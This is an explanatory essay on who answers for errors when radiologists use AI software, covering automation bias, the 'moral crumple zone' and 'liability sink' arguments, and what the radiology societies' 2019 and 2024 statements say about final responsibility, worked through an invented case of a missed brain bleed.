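# Final responsibility for AI output in radiology: professional statements, device rules and the radiologist's liability

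## How AI is used in reading scans, and what "responsible" can mean

Radiologists are physicians who specialise in diagnosing disease from images such as X-rays, magnetic resonance scans and computed tomography (CT), which combines many X-ray measurements into cross-sections of the body. The radiologist writes and signs a report on each reading, and other doctors use that report to decide on treatment, often without studying the scan themselves.

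Software has helped radiologists read scans for about thirty years. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, describes how the early systems searched for features that engineers had specified, such as the shape or texture of a lesion. Current systems learn what to look for from large sets of images. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports that three-quarters of UK radiology departments used AI in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, up from 69% in 2024, and that 58% used it to help identify features on scans. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of the US neuroradiology departments surveyed used AI, mainly for stroke.

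A physician still signs the report, with few exceptions. Professional societies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European law all treat imaging AI mainly as an aid to that physician, who therefore answers for a reading that AI has partly shaped. Critics think this is unfair, because the radiologist may be blamed for errors that began elsewhere. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the stage of the reading at which the software is used, and on what "responsible" means.

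### From scanner to signed report

When a patient in an emergency department has a head CT at night, a technologist runs the scanner, and the images go to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the database and viewer radiologists use. The scan joins other patients' scans on a worklist. A radiologist, perhaps the only one on duty, opens it, scrolls through the slices, compares them with any earlier scans, dictates the findings and signs the report. The emergency doctor reads the report and either treats the patient or sends them home.

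Triage software analyses images as they arrive, before anyone has looked at them. If it finds a pattern that suggests bleeding, it moves the scan up the worklist or sends an alert. It doesn't make a diagnosis and changes only the order in which scans are read, though moving one patient's scan up also moves other patients' scans down.

Other tools work once the radiologist has opened the scan, marking a suspicious spot with an outline or arrow, or showing a score beside the image. In concurrent reading, these marks are visible from the start. In second reading, the radiologist first reads the scan alone and then uses the software as a check. The order matters because a radiologist who has already formed a view can compare it with the software's marks.

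Radiologists may have to check several places for the AI results on one scan. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) opens with a chest CT on which one tool writes its findings into the PACS, another posts a risk score to its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. Brady and colleagues write that in most PACS installations the radiologist cannot correct the software's result, though the doctors who ordered the scan can often see it. A wrong mark can therefore remain in the record alongside a signed report that contradicts it.

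Palmer (2026) explains in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that older tools highlight a spot for the radiologist to review and write up, whereas generative AI can process the entire image and draft many of the findings. Harrison.ai describes one such system in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The software combines the new image with earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history to produce a draft that the radiologist reviews, edits and approves. The FDA has not cleared it, and the designation is only a status for promising devices still on their way to market. In the company's pilot study, the draft cut reporting time by 49%. That figure does not separate time saved on typing from time saved on looking at the image, a distinction that makes a large difference to the radiologist's control over the result.

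Using AI to draft reports is still uncommon. The Royal College of Radiologists found it in 11% of UK departments, but counted it as an administrative use, so the figure may well include tools that work only on text.

Autonomous AI is at the far end of the range, where the result goes into care without a physician reviewing that scan. Sectra's product page *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* says that its ChestLink software identifies adult chest X-rays with no abnormal findings, then reports them and signs them off without a radiologist reading them. Every other X-ray goes to the worklist. ChestLink has European certification for this use, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. The American College of Radiology, the main professional body for radiology in the United States, tells patients in its handout *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*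 that the FDA has authorised no device to interpret radiology images without a doctor.

### Who controls what

The developer has the most control over the software. It chooses the images used for training, the threshold at which the software flags a scan, and the timing and content of updates. It also writes the statement of intended use, which sets out the device's purpose and intended users. The regulator decides whether the evidence supports that use and whether the product may be sold, but it does not see how a particular hospital then sets the product up.

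The deployer, meaning the hospital or practice that buys and uses the software, controls that setup, and much depends on it. The deployer chooses the product, decides which scans pass through it, trains the staff and sets how many scans one radiologist must read in a shift. It is also best placed to notice when accuracy falls. Brady and colleagues warn that error rates in use can differ substantially from those in testing when the scanners, scanning protocols or patients differ. They cite an update to a commercial breast-screening product that changed the share of women recalled for further tests so much that the threshold needed recalibration. They also imagine a hospital whose bleed detector gets worse on one CT machine after that machine's software is upgraded. A radiologist reading one scan at a time would have little chance of working that out, but someone comparing results across machines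 could.

Brady and colleagues report that when the European Society of Radiology surveyed its members, a large majority of those who answered did not regularly assess the AI software's accuracy. The American College of Radiology's council has since approved a guideline on how practices should choose AI tools, evaluate them before use and monitor them afterwards, the College announced in *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026). The College also runs a registry in which a practice can compare its tools, including those that look for bleeding inside the skull, with national figures.

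The radiologist decides how long to look at a scan, how much weight to give a mark, what to write and whether to sign. The radiologist can also overrule the software, but only on scans that reach the screen and only within the time the worklist allows. The patient has almost no control. Brady and colleagues think patients should at least know when a hospital uses AI on their images, but a patient in an emergency department at night can hardly choose another hospital.

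### One missed bleed, four variants

An invented case will help to keep the arguments apart. A woman of seventy who takes blood thinners falls at home, hits her head, and has a head CT at two in the morning. The images show a thin crescent of blood between the brain and the skull. Her doctors learn of it too late, the bleed grows, and she is left with brain damage that earlier treatment would probably have prevented. What happened in between differs:

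- **(a)** The software marked the bleed. The radiologist looked at the mark, took it for one of the streaks that bone produces on CT, and reported a normal scan.
- **(b)** The software marked nothing. The radiologist, with that clean result on the screen, saw nothing either and reported a normal scan.
- **(c)** Triage software did not flag the scan and left it near the bottom of a long queue, while flagged scans went ahead of it. The radiologist who opened it four hours later saw the bleed at once and reported it correctly.
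- **(d)** An autonomous system classed the scan as normal and issued the report. No radiologist opened it.

Variant (d) is hypothetical in the United States, and the European example, ChestLink, handles chest X-rays, not head scans. The other variants need only the kinds of software that hospitals already use.

False alarms help explain the radiologist's decision in (a), which looks careless in hindsight because the answer was on the screen. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital does 1,000 head CTs at night and 50 of them show a bleed. The software catches 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of the clean scans. It therefore flags 45 scans with a bleed and 95 without one, so about two flags in three are false alarms. Of the 860 unflagged scans, 5 contain a bleed, or roughly 0.6%. A radiologist who has worked with this software for a year will have correctly dismissed many flags and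 will almost never have had reason to doubt a clean result. Dismissing flags and trusting clean results both make sense on average, but the first habit can lead to variant (a) and the second to variant (b).

Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to examine how often a flag or a clean result is correct on local scans, because those figures affect how users respond to the tool. The rarer the disease, the larger the share of flags that are false.

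The second habit, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output against contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine missed. Brady and colleagues divide the errors into two types. In an error of omission, the human fails to notice, or disregards, a failure of the tool; variant (b) may be an example. In an error of commission, the human accepts the machine's decision despite evidence against it. For example, the software might have marked a harmless speck of calcium as blood, and the radiologist, though doubtful, might have reported a bleed, leading the woman's doctors to stop her blood thinners needlessly. Fatigue and thin staffing probably make both types more likely, and night shifts tend to involve both conditions.

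Experiments have produced automation bias even in very experienced readers, but it is hard to identify in a single case. The radiologist in (b) might have missed the bleed even without the software, and there is no way to check. Variant (a) may show the opposite fault, too little reliance on a tool that was right, but again one case is not enough to tell a bad habit from an honest misjudgement of a difficult image.

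### Four senses of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for the woman's injury may be asking any of four questions.

People who ask who was responsible for reading a scan may want to know who had the task. The radiologist on duty had the job of reading the scan, and someone at the hospital had the job of keeping the software working. They may be asking who must explain the reading to the profession, either to colleagues at a review meeting or, in a serious case, to the body that grants medical licences. They may mean moral blame, which depends on what someone knew, what they could have done, and how much care they took. Or they may mean legal liability, the duty to pay for harm, which a court may enforce or the parties may settle.

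Often all four apply to the same person, which is why one word is usually enough, but a person can easily have some without the others. Suppose the bleed in (b) was so faint that most careful radiologists would have missed it. The radiologist had the task and may have to explain the report to colleagues, but deserves no blame. Now suppose a radiologist signs a head CT as normal after barely glancing at it, and an emergency doctor happens to look at the images and catches the bleed in time. The radiologist deserves blame and may face questions from the profession, but owes no compensation because the patient was not injured.

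Liability can also fall on people who did nothing wrong. In many legal systems, a hospital must pay for the negligence of a doctor it employs, even if its managers were not at fault. Brady and Neri (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, point out that software that counts as a medical device in the EU comes under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. They also note that doctors in many countries carry insurance, so the person who owes the damages may not bear the cost.

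In variant (c), the radiologist read the scan correctly as soon as it came up. A manager who knew that the triage software had been missing bleeds and left it running might deserve blame, even though reading scans was never the manager's job. It is also possible that nobody does. The software contributed to the injury in (b), (c) and (d), but only as a cause, since a program cannot lose a licence or pay compensation.

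Final responsibility, the phrase most often applied to the radiologist, covers the first two senses. It describes the position of the person who makes the final judgement on a scan and answers for the signed report. A radiologist can hold that position without deserving blame for a particular error or owing anyone money. The radiologist also keeps it when others share the liability. Brady and colleagues write that liability may extend to the developer and the hospital when care falls short, but in variants (a) and (b) reading the scan would still have been the radiologist's job. In variant (d) no radiologist held the position, so the woman's lawyers would have to start with the company that made the software and the hospital that switched it on.

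## What the charges of "moral crumple zone" and "liability sink" claim

Both charges describe a person who answers for more than they control. "Moral crumple zone", a phrase from a study of industrial and transport accidents, is about blame. "Liability sink", from a short paper on clinical AI in Britain, is about damages. A radiologist can be one without being the other, so evidence for one charge does not necessarily support the other.

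### The crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by folding in a crash and absorbing some of the force. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the human nearest to it may absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. This can happen by design or by accident.

Elish builds the idea mainly from two disasters. In March 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank.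 Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the core, more than a third of which melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects to explaining the accident by their actions alone. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that concealed the state of the plant.

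The second disaster is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which cannot work without them, disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, although recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. Elish notes that the French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the system gave, while American news outlets opened their reports with the pilots' role.

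Elish's explanation of why the pilots were blamed is the part of her argument that applies best to radiology. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An autopilot that switches off in a storm has therefore done what its certificate requires, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed. The same reasoning could be applied to the invented bleed detector from the previous section, which misses one bleed in ten while performing exactly as its maker described. Someone who looks for a malfunction after a miss won't find one in the software and will probably blame the radiologist.

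In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal rejected the pilot-centred account of flight 447. It convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The presiding judge said that nothing could be held against the pilots. Both companies plan to appeal, Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports. The verdict supports Elish's reading of the accident. It is also evidence that blame can move off the operator after a court has examined the details for eight weeks, although this verdict came seventeen years after the crash.

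Elish doesn't think every automated system produces a crumple zone, and offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. In the 1980s this radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation while its display indicated that it had not, so the technician delivered the dose again. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

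Elish uses the contrast between these cases to identify some conditions that make a crumple zone likely. People tend to blame the operator straight after a widely publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. But the Therac-25 overdoses became public almost two years after the first one, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. What the operator knew and could do also matters. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of trouble except patients who felt pain, whereas the Three Mile Island operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The pilots had enough information, but the system left them badly placed to act on it. Finally, a crumple zone is more likely when the technology performs as designed, as the reactor's safety system and the aircraft's automation largely did and the Therac-25 did not.

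Radiology fits some of these conditions better than others. A missed bleed will seldom make the news, so the people assigning blame are more likely to be colleagues, a licensing body or a jury. They have time to study the evidence, which may help the radiologist, but they also know how the case ended. Radiology fits the condition about the operator's position more closely. A radiologist has the image on the screen and so resembles the pilots more than the Therac-25 technicians, whose ignorance was obvious to everyone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a similar medical example, in which a chatbot recommends medicines that could harm the patient, and the nurse responsible for checking its output takes the blame for missing the mistake.

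Elish calls operators "liability sponges" in passing, but says the article is about cultural perceptions of blame, particularly in America, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. Perceptions of fault may well influence official reports and legal rules, but they are a separate matter from who ends up paying.

### The liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) address the legal side in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. By analogy with a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a device, a liability sink is a clinician who absorbs the liability for an AI recommendation after having little part in producing it. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at the Bradford hospitals, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

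The argument starts from the usual design of decision-support software, which takes in electronic data and produces a recommendation that the clinician either accepts or replaces with another decision. In the paper's example, the software recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and the recommendation may make them doubt their own sound judgement. Deciding first and checking the software afterwards helps only when the recommendation matches the clinician's decision. If it differs, the clinician faces the same choice as before and cannot see how the software reached its answer. In its guidance, NHS England nevertheless requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision and warns that the clinician may be legally accountable for it.

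Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) states that a doctor risks an allegation of negligence by rejecting a correct output and becomes the obvious target for a claim by following a wrong one. Medical Protection defends doctors against such claims, so it has an interest in the matter.

Lawton and colleagues then give reasons why an injured patient's lawyer might sue the clinician rather than the developer. The clinician made the last decision before the harm, so a negligence claim against the clinician takes less evidence than a claim against anyone involved earlier. A patient suing the developer would have to prove a defect in opaque software, under product liability rules that fit software badly in England and Wales. Suing the clinician also brings in the employer, who can pay. A clinician who loses could ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but would have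 to show that the developer was also liable, and the developer may have excluded such claims by contract.

These claims are predictions. Lawton and colleagues describe no lawsuit in which a clinician absorbed liability for an AI error in this way, and Medical Protection's two case studies are hypothetical. In one, AI screens a chest X-ray and highlights nothing. This reassures the radiologist, who reports no significant abnormality and misses a lung cancer. Medical Protection thinks the radiologist and the developer should both be liable to the patient. It objects only to the radiologist paying alone, which is a milder position than the phrase "liability sink" might suggest.

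As remedies, Lawton and colleagues discuss insurance schemes that would pool the risk between clinicians and developers, and suggest that Britain may need to extend product liability to software. Their more distinctive proposal is to change what the software displays. It could predict blood test results or the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, rather than recommend insulin, and leave the decision to the clinician and patient. A more advanced system might also talk to the patient directly. The clinician would probably still be liable, but Lawton and colleagues think clinicians should be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understand and control.

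They place most current radiology AI on the better side of this line, because it highlights areas and possible diagnoses without completing the report. If they are right, their argument applies less to a radiologist who uses a bleed detector than to one who approves reports drafted by AI. But the line isn't very sharp, because a mark over a crescent of blood is close to a recommendation to report a bleed, and a scan with no marks can act as a recommendation to move on.

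### Blame without damages, and damages without blame

The crash of Flight 447 shows that blame and financial liability can fall on different parties. Much of the news coverage blamed the pilots, who had died, but Air France paid the families €17,500 per victim in 2009, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

The same can happen to a radiologist. Suppose the radiologist in variant (b), where both the software and the radiologist missed the bleed, works for a public hospital. Colleagues decide that the reading was careless, and the hospital settles the claim out of its own budget before any court has ruled. If the radiologist had little real chance of catching the error, the radiologist is a moral crumple zone but not a liability sink, because the radiologist owes nothing. The example depends on the settlement because, as Lawton and colleagues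 point out, when an employer pays for an employee's negligence after a trial, it pays because the court has first found the employee at fault.

Now suppose the radiologist works in private practice and carries personal insurance. Colleagues look at the images, agree that most of them would have missed such a faint bleed, and think no worse of the radiologist. The insurer settles anyway because a trial would cost more, and the software company pays nothing. The radiologist bears the legal liability although nobody blames them.

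### How a responsibility gap differs

Both charges describe cases where someone is held responsible for the harm, though perhaps the wrong person, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody can fairly be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. He argues that this rule fails for machines that keep learning in use, because neither party can predict what such a machine will do, and so neither has enough control to deserve the blame.

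One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places without a senior pathologist. In a footnote, Matthias considers a "trivial solution", in which a human expert verifies each diagnosis and assumes responsibility for it, but dismisses it because nobody would need the machine if such an expert were available. Radiology has adopted it anyway, because hospitals want the software even when they have the expert. A named person nearly always answers for the report, and the two charges are about whether that is fair to them.

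Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call Matthias's problem the culpability gap and distinguish it from gaps in people's ability to explain decisions or their readiness to prevent harm. In a culpability gap, everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They add that the resulting frustration may strengthen the desire for a scapegoat, which would be one way a culpability gap could lead to a moral crumple zone.

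Other philosophers deny that medical AI creates a responsibility gap. According to *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), the designer is responsible for the system's design and performance, and a harm nobody could have foreseen is like an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug.

The charges can hold whether or not there is a gap. If there is one, nobody deserves the blame, so it is unfair to put it on the radiologist. If there isn't, somebody else may deserve a larger share. But a complete gap is hard to reconcile with the complaint that more powerful parties are escaping responsibility, because they would have a good excuse too.

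### The charge as an argument

Applied to radiology, the charge has four premises:

1. Official positions place final responsibility on the radiologist.
2. For some AI errors, the radiologist has little real power to prevent the harm.
3. Blame falls on the radiologist out of proportion to that power.
4. Parties with more control, mainly the developer and the hospital, have a shield against blame or liability.

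*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of research on clinicians working with AI, suggests how the first premise might hold without the others. Thirteen of the papers it covers keep responsibility with the clinician. Two point out that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decisions for which the clinician remains responsible.

The crumple zone charge needs premises 2, 3 and 4. Without premise 2, the radiologist may deserve the blame. Without premise 3, nobody is blaming the radiologist, however powerless they are. Premise 4 is needed because Elish means more than a scapegoat by the term. Blaming the operator must also protect the system and, in practice, the people behind it. Premise 1 would help explain the blame but isn't necessary, since colleagues can blame a radiologist whatever the professional societies have written.

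The liability sink charge does not need premise 3, as the example of the privately insured radiologist shows. It relies on premises 1 and 4 together. The radiologist is easy to sue because they make the final decision, and if everyone else is hard to sue, the radiologist may be liable for the whole sum. Premise 2 makes that unfair. Even if premises 1, 2 and 4 are all true, the patient may lose in court or never sue, in which case the patient bears the loss and the radiologist is not a liability sink.

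The crumple zone charge also requires premises 2 and 3 to be true of the same errors. Radiologists might be blamed mainly for errors they could have caught, and seldom for errors they had no power over. In that case, the evidence for each premise could look convincing on its own even though the charge was false.

The four variants of the missed bleed show that the strength of the charges depends on the kind of error. Variant (a), in which the software marked the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the mark, supports them least, because the software was right and the radiologist had both the image and the mark. A critic could reply that the radiologist had learned to dismiss flags because the developer or the hospital chose a threshold that produces so many false alarms. That seems a good reason to blame the radiologist somewhat less and to question the threshold, but it does not make the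 radiologist powerless. A radiologist who pays damages in (a) is paying largely for their own mistake.

Both charges fit variant (b) best, which is nearly identical to Medical Protection's X-ray case. The radiologist could see the image, so premise 2 depends on how visible the bleed was and whether the software's clean result made the radiologist less likely to notice it. If it did, the software contributed to the error, and the radiologist could hardly have detected its effect on their own judgment. The developer could still truthfully say that the product had performed within its stated accuracy.

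In variant (c), where the triage software left the scan in the queue for four hours, premise 2 is plainly true, since the radiologist had no power over a scan they had not opened. But premise 3 is doubtful, because final responsibility covers the reading, and the reading was correct. Blaming the radiologist for the delay would create the clearest moral crumple zone of the four variants, though the Therac-25 case suggests that people who so clearly could not have known tend to escape blame. The patient's lawyer would more likely pursue a claim against the hospital that set up the queue, or against the developer.

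Neither charge can apply to a radiologist in variant (d), because no radiologist opened the scan. The emergency doctor who relied on the autonomous report is the nearest human and could become the crumple zone instead. Lawton and colleagues expect that autonomous systems may test the difficulties of suing a developer, because no clinician is nearby to absorb the liability. If the developer and the hospital could both show that they had taken every reasonable precaution, a responsibility gap would be more plausible in (d) than in any other variant.

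## What the radiology societies say about final responsibility

The first premise of the charge is that official positions place final responsibility on the radiologist. The main texts on this are two joint statements by radiology societies, one from 2019 and one from 2024. The 2019 statement contains a sentence that matches the critics' premise almost exactly, but the sentences around it support them less.

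### The 2019 statement

Seven societies issued the first statement: the American College of Radiology (ACR), the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the European Society of Radiology, the Canadian Association of Radiologists, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), its European counterpart, and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Patient advocates, a philosophy professor and lawyers wrote it with society representatives, and they took comments from patients, radiologists and regulators before publishing it in October 2019. The societies wanted to give the people who build and use imaging AI a common understanding of the ethical issues. SIIM (2019) fairly called the text "aspirational", and neither this statement nor its successor is law.

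Geis, Brady and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, write that radiologists will "remain ultimately responsible for patient care" and that responsibility and accountability should stay with "human designers or operators". The critics' argument depends on the first statement. The second concerns the AI itself and includes the people who built the software. Suppose a bleed detector gets worse after the hospital upgrades a CT scanner. Under both statements, the radiologist is still responsible for the reading of each head CT, but whoever designed or operates the detector is responsible for its fault.

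Geis and colleagues don't define "operator". It could mean the radiologist who looks at the software's marks, or the hospital that set the threshold and chose which scans the software processes. Their "or" probably shouldn't be read to mean that one answerable party is enough, because the abstract of *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* has "designers and operators", qualified by "for the foreseeable future". They seem mainly to be contrasting humans with machines, since they write nearby that liability ultimately falls to humans, and that humans must anticipate how a model may go wrong because an AI has no concept of fairness. That rules out blaming the program, but it leaves open how the people involved should divide the responsibility.

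Geis and colleagues devote one strong sentence to developers, saying that they ultimately need to meet the same "do no harm" standard as physicians. But Geis and colleagues write that the radiologist's responsibility "will remain", so it already exists. Somebody would still have to create the developer's, and they do not suggest who. It is also unclear what the standard would require. "Do no harm" is a maxim of medical ethics, and a doctor who harms a patient despite taking reasonable care is not usually negligent. A developer whose detector misses one bleed in ten, the rate it advertised, could argue that it had met the standard in the same sense that doctors do.

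The 2019 statement leaves legal liability unresolved, including how far a physician can delegate diagnosis to a machine without greater exposure to malpractice claims. According to the statement, it will probably be hard to work out how much of a harm came from the data, the algorithm or the way people used it, and different settings may end up with different liability rules. A critic who cites the statement as assigning legal liability to radiologists is therefore misreading it.

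The same statement provides some of the best support for premise 2, that the radiologist has little real power over some AI errors. It warns that radiologists reading quickly are prone to miss a tool's failures, especially when the software relies on features too subtle for a human to see. It describes current models, with well over 100 million parameters, as virtually incomprehensible, yet it also wants everyone involved at any stage of a product's life to understand the product deeply. A radiologist can't deeply understand a model that is incomprehensible. The statement adds that automation bias may do more damage in poorer regions because no local radiologist is there to veto the result. It therefore relies on the veto as a safeguard while describing conditions in which even a radiologist who is present would struggle to use it.

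### What changed in 2024

Five societies issued the second statement: ACR, RSNA, the European and Canadian societies, and the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR). It is much more practical than the first. RSNA quoted co-author John Mongan, who described it as a guide for practising radiologists and a roadmap for developers and regulators. Five journals published it at the same time. According to a note on the version by Brady and colleagues in RSNA's journal, the society's board endorsed the article and the journal neither reviewed nor edited it. The statement is therefore good evidence of what the societies think, but that journal's referees did not check its empirical claims.

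In their summary of the 2019 messages, Brady and colleagues write that ultimate responsibility and accountability for AI remains with its "human designers and operators". The 2019 abstract also used "and". The summary leaves out "for the foreseeable future", which may be only an editorial cut. It also omits the sentence saying that radiologists remain ultimately responsible for patient care. Nothing suggests that the societies had changed their minds about this, but a critic who wants to quote that sentence has to use the 2019 text.

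The statement's most important point about liability is that it may extend to the developer and the hospital "in addition to the clinician". The woman with the missed bleed in variant (b), where the software marked nothing and the radiologist saw nothing, might then have three parties to sue instead of one. If all three paid, the radiologist's share would be smaller. But the societies don't release the clinician from liability, and they describe its extension to the other parties only as a possibility, without demanding it.

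Most of the statement addresses people other than the radiologist at the workstation. Brady and colleagues want regulators to insist on a plan for checking quality after sale and, at a minimum, a named vendor contact to whom users can report unexpected errors. They want developers of hard-to-explain tools to produce stronger evidence, such as tests at several hospitals. They ask buyers to consider how often each kind of error happens, how likely someone is to notice it, how likely someone is to correct it, and what happens to the patient if it isn't corrected.

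The question about noticing matters a great deal for the bleed detector. In the illustrative hospital from the first section, the software wrongly flagged 95 clean scans and missed 5 bleeds. A false flag directs the radiologist to a particular spot, where they can see that nothing is wrong, but when the software misses a bleed, it marks nothing for them to check. The misses are fewer, but they are harder to notice and do more harm when nobody does. A hospital that took this advice seriously would worry more about the misses, and would not assume that a radiologist who is good at dismissing false flags is equally good at spotting bleeds the software missed.

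Brady and colleagues also warn about de-skilling. Radiologists who leave a task to the software may get worse at it, which is a particular problem if the hospital expects them to take over when the software fails. The pilots of Air France flight 447 were in a similar position when the autopilot disconnected.

In their section on monitoring, Brady and colleagues make a surprisingly optimistic inference: because almost all approved tools assist radiologists rather than replace them, users typically identify a tool's failures before the report is final and treatment begins. They cite no evidence for this, and elsewhere they describe an experiment in which even the most experienced mammogram readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category.

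The sentence explicitly covers triage software, where it fits especially badly. In variant (c), the radiologist spotted the bleed before finalising the report, which was correct but four hours late. The error was the delay, so catching it at that point did nothing for the patient.

The same optimism affects how hospitals would detect a failing tool. For tools whose findings radiologists also report, Brady and colleagues suggest comparing the software's output with the radiologist's final report, treating the report as correct. This works well for variant (a), where the two disagree, but in variant (b) both are negative, so the missed bleed counts as a success. The more a radiologist relies on the software, the more often they will agree with it, and the more accurate both will appear. Brady and colleagues accept that labels taken from reports may differ in strength from those in the original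 validation studies, but they don't discuss this problem.

Brady and colleagues also mention rerunning the software regularly on a fixed set of difficult cases with known answers. This would catch a bad software update, but it would probably miss the effect of a scanner upgrade because the cases predate the upgrade. A hospital would therefore need several methods, and they think building continuous monitoring in-house would cost too much for most institutions. When they wrote, they knew of no specific rule requiring manufacturers to do this monitoring for hospitals.

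### Two kinds of AI, and conditions for autonomy

Brady and colleagues distinguish augmentative AI, which a radiologist works with, from autonomous AI. Their main concern about augmentative AI is that radiologists will rely on it too little, as perhaps in variant (a), or too much, as perhaps in variant (b).

Brady and colleagues propose teaching radiologists where a tool tends to fail, showing them how confident it is in a result, choosing more accurate tools, and measuring how well radiologist and software perform together. These are sensible suggestions, but most of them work by changing the radiologist. The paper also says that burnout and heavy workloads weaken a person's sense of being accountable, and calls both ubiquitous in radiology. It doesn't propose limiting how many scans one person reads in a shift, which would seem an obvious response.

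For autonomous AI, they set stricter conditions:

- The system meets stringent performance standards, and testing continues after installation.
- Someone has studied how it fails, since accuracy figures from the vendor or the approval process may not hold locally.
- Continuous monitoring is ready before the system goes into use.
- Staff know what a failure looks like and have a simple way to switch the system off.
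- People can see what the system has done and can tell that the system did it.
- The hospital has a process for dealing with a failure so that it does not recur.

Brady and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring condition is the hardest to meet. The methods are not mature, and a system that starts making errors will keep making them until there are enough for anyone to be sure. They raise the possibility of checking a random sample of cases against the correct answer, but this could be slow. In the illustrative hospital, about 0.6% of the scans the software called negative contained a bleed. If the software deteriorated and missed twice as many, the figure would rise to about 1.2%, but a radiologist who rechecked 100 randomly chosen negative scans would still have about a 31% chance of finding no missed bleeds. Finding one would be only weak evidence of deterioration, since one miss in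 100 would not have been unusual before.

Brady and colleagues suggest two quicker warnings: testing whether a scan resembles the images used in training, and running several AI models on the same scan to see whether they disagree. Neither requires knowing the right answer. But models trained on similar images could easily miss the same faint bleed.

The section on autonomy does not say who answers for the result. The general formula about designers and operators presumably applies. In variant (d), where no radiologist opened the scan, the operator would most naturally be the hospital. But the conditions require trained staff who can recognise failures and switch the system off, and a hospital may well give that job to a radiologist. If people then treat that radiologist as finally responsible for each automated report, the radiologist will be answering for scans they never saw. That would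 be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone than anything in current practice. The societies could prevent this by distinguishing responsibility for supervising a system from responsibility for reading a scan, which the 2024 statement does not do.

Brady and colleagues don't expect autonomy to arrive quickly. They want regulators to distinguish clearly between advisory, semi-automated and automated systems and to require more evidence as automation increases. Even declaring a scan normal can affect treatment directly, and they suspect that such decisions will need human co-supervision for some time. ACR and RSNA had earlier taken a firmer position. According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they asked the FDA in a joint letter to hold off on developing regulatory pathways for autonomous AI in radiology, including software that only identifies normal scans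 or rules out critical diseases. One of their reasons was that nobody had research-based criteria for ensuring that such software would work equally well at different hospitals. Their request covered software like ChestLink, the European product that signs off normal chest X-rays.

### How far the two statements support the premise

The profession assigns final responsibility to radiologists. Both statements assume that a radiologist reads the scan and finalizes the report, and the 2019 statement makes the radiologist ultimately responsible for the patient's care.

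The statements assign responsibility for the AI to its designers and operators, call the legal position unsettled, and expect that developers and hospitals may also be liable. They therefore don't support the premise if it means that the radiologist should be solely responsible or should pay damages. They also never make the radiologist responsible for a delay in the queue.

A critic could reasonably reply that the radiologist is already responsible under these texts, while the developer's responsibility depends on what courts and legislators do later. A statement can share responsibility on paper and still leave one party with nearly all of it in practice. That seems correct, so the statements are compatible with radiologists becoming liability sinks. But then the problem lies with the law and with whoever fails to change it, and the argument depends on premise 4.

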